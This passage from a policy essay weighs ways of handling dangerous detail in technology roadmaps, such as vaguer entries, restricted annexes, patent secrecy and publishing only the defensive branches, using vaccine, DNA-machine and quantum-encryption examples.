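One remedy is to publish less detail. A roadmap could include "faster way to grow vaccine ingredients" without naming the most promising method. This works best when the general idea is harmless and the danger is in the technique. But a funder can't tell from a broad entry which laboratory to support, or whether several methods would each be enough. Outside experts can't check it either, so mistakes are more likely to go uncorrected. The chip roadmap would have been little use without detail, because suppliers needed to know exactly what to build and by when.

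Another option is to put the sensitive parts in a restricted annex. If only three funders read the map, as in the last row of the table, the danger becomes no more likely, but the chance of the defence rises by only 6 points instead of 24. Most of the benefit Sandberg describes is lost because most possible funders never see the project.

Secrecy can also do lasting harm. The United States can order inventors to keep a patent application secret if publishing it would harm national security. Sandberg reports that the system seems to have kept technologies out of the public domain, but that it also reduced later inventions and commercial use, even after officials lifted the orders. Putting a protective technology in a restricted annex could likewise hold back its development and use. The annex may also leak. If 50 people can read it and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of passing it on,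 the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 40 per cent.

Mapmakers can also leave out the dangerous branches and show only the defences. A funder can still see what is holding up a vaccine, but not whether the same step is holding up the virus, and so can't tell whether paying to speed it up will help. In the earlier example, saving a year on the DNA machine closed the gap when the machine was delaying only the vaccine, but achieved nothing when it was delaying both. A list of missing defences can also show an attacker where people are unprotected.

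Leaving dangerous technologies out of a published roadmap has the fewest drawbacks when they share few prerequisites with the defences against them. Planners could have mapped the replacement of vulnerable encryption without explaining how to build a quantum computer, because the new encryption methods run on ordinary computers and the threat was already widely known. In biology, defensive and dangerous work often share tools and knowledge. Planners there could publish the defensive part of the roadmap in full and show the rest only to a few independent reviewers, who could check each shared prerequisite before anyone funded faster work on it. Funders would then have to trust advice without seeing the reasons for it, and the reviewers would need to understand the dangerous technologies well enough to give it.
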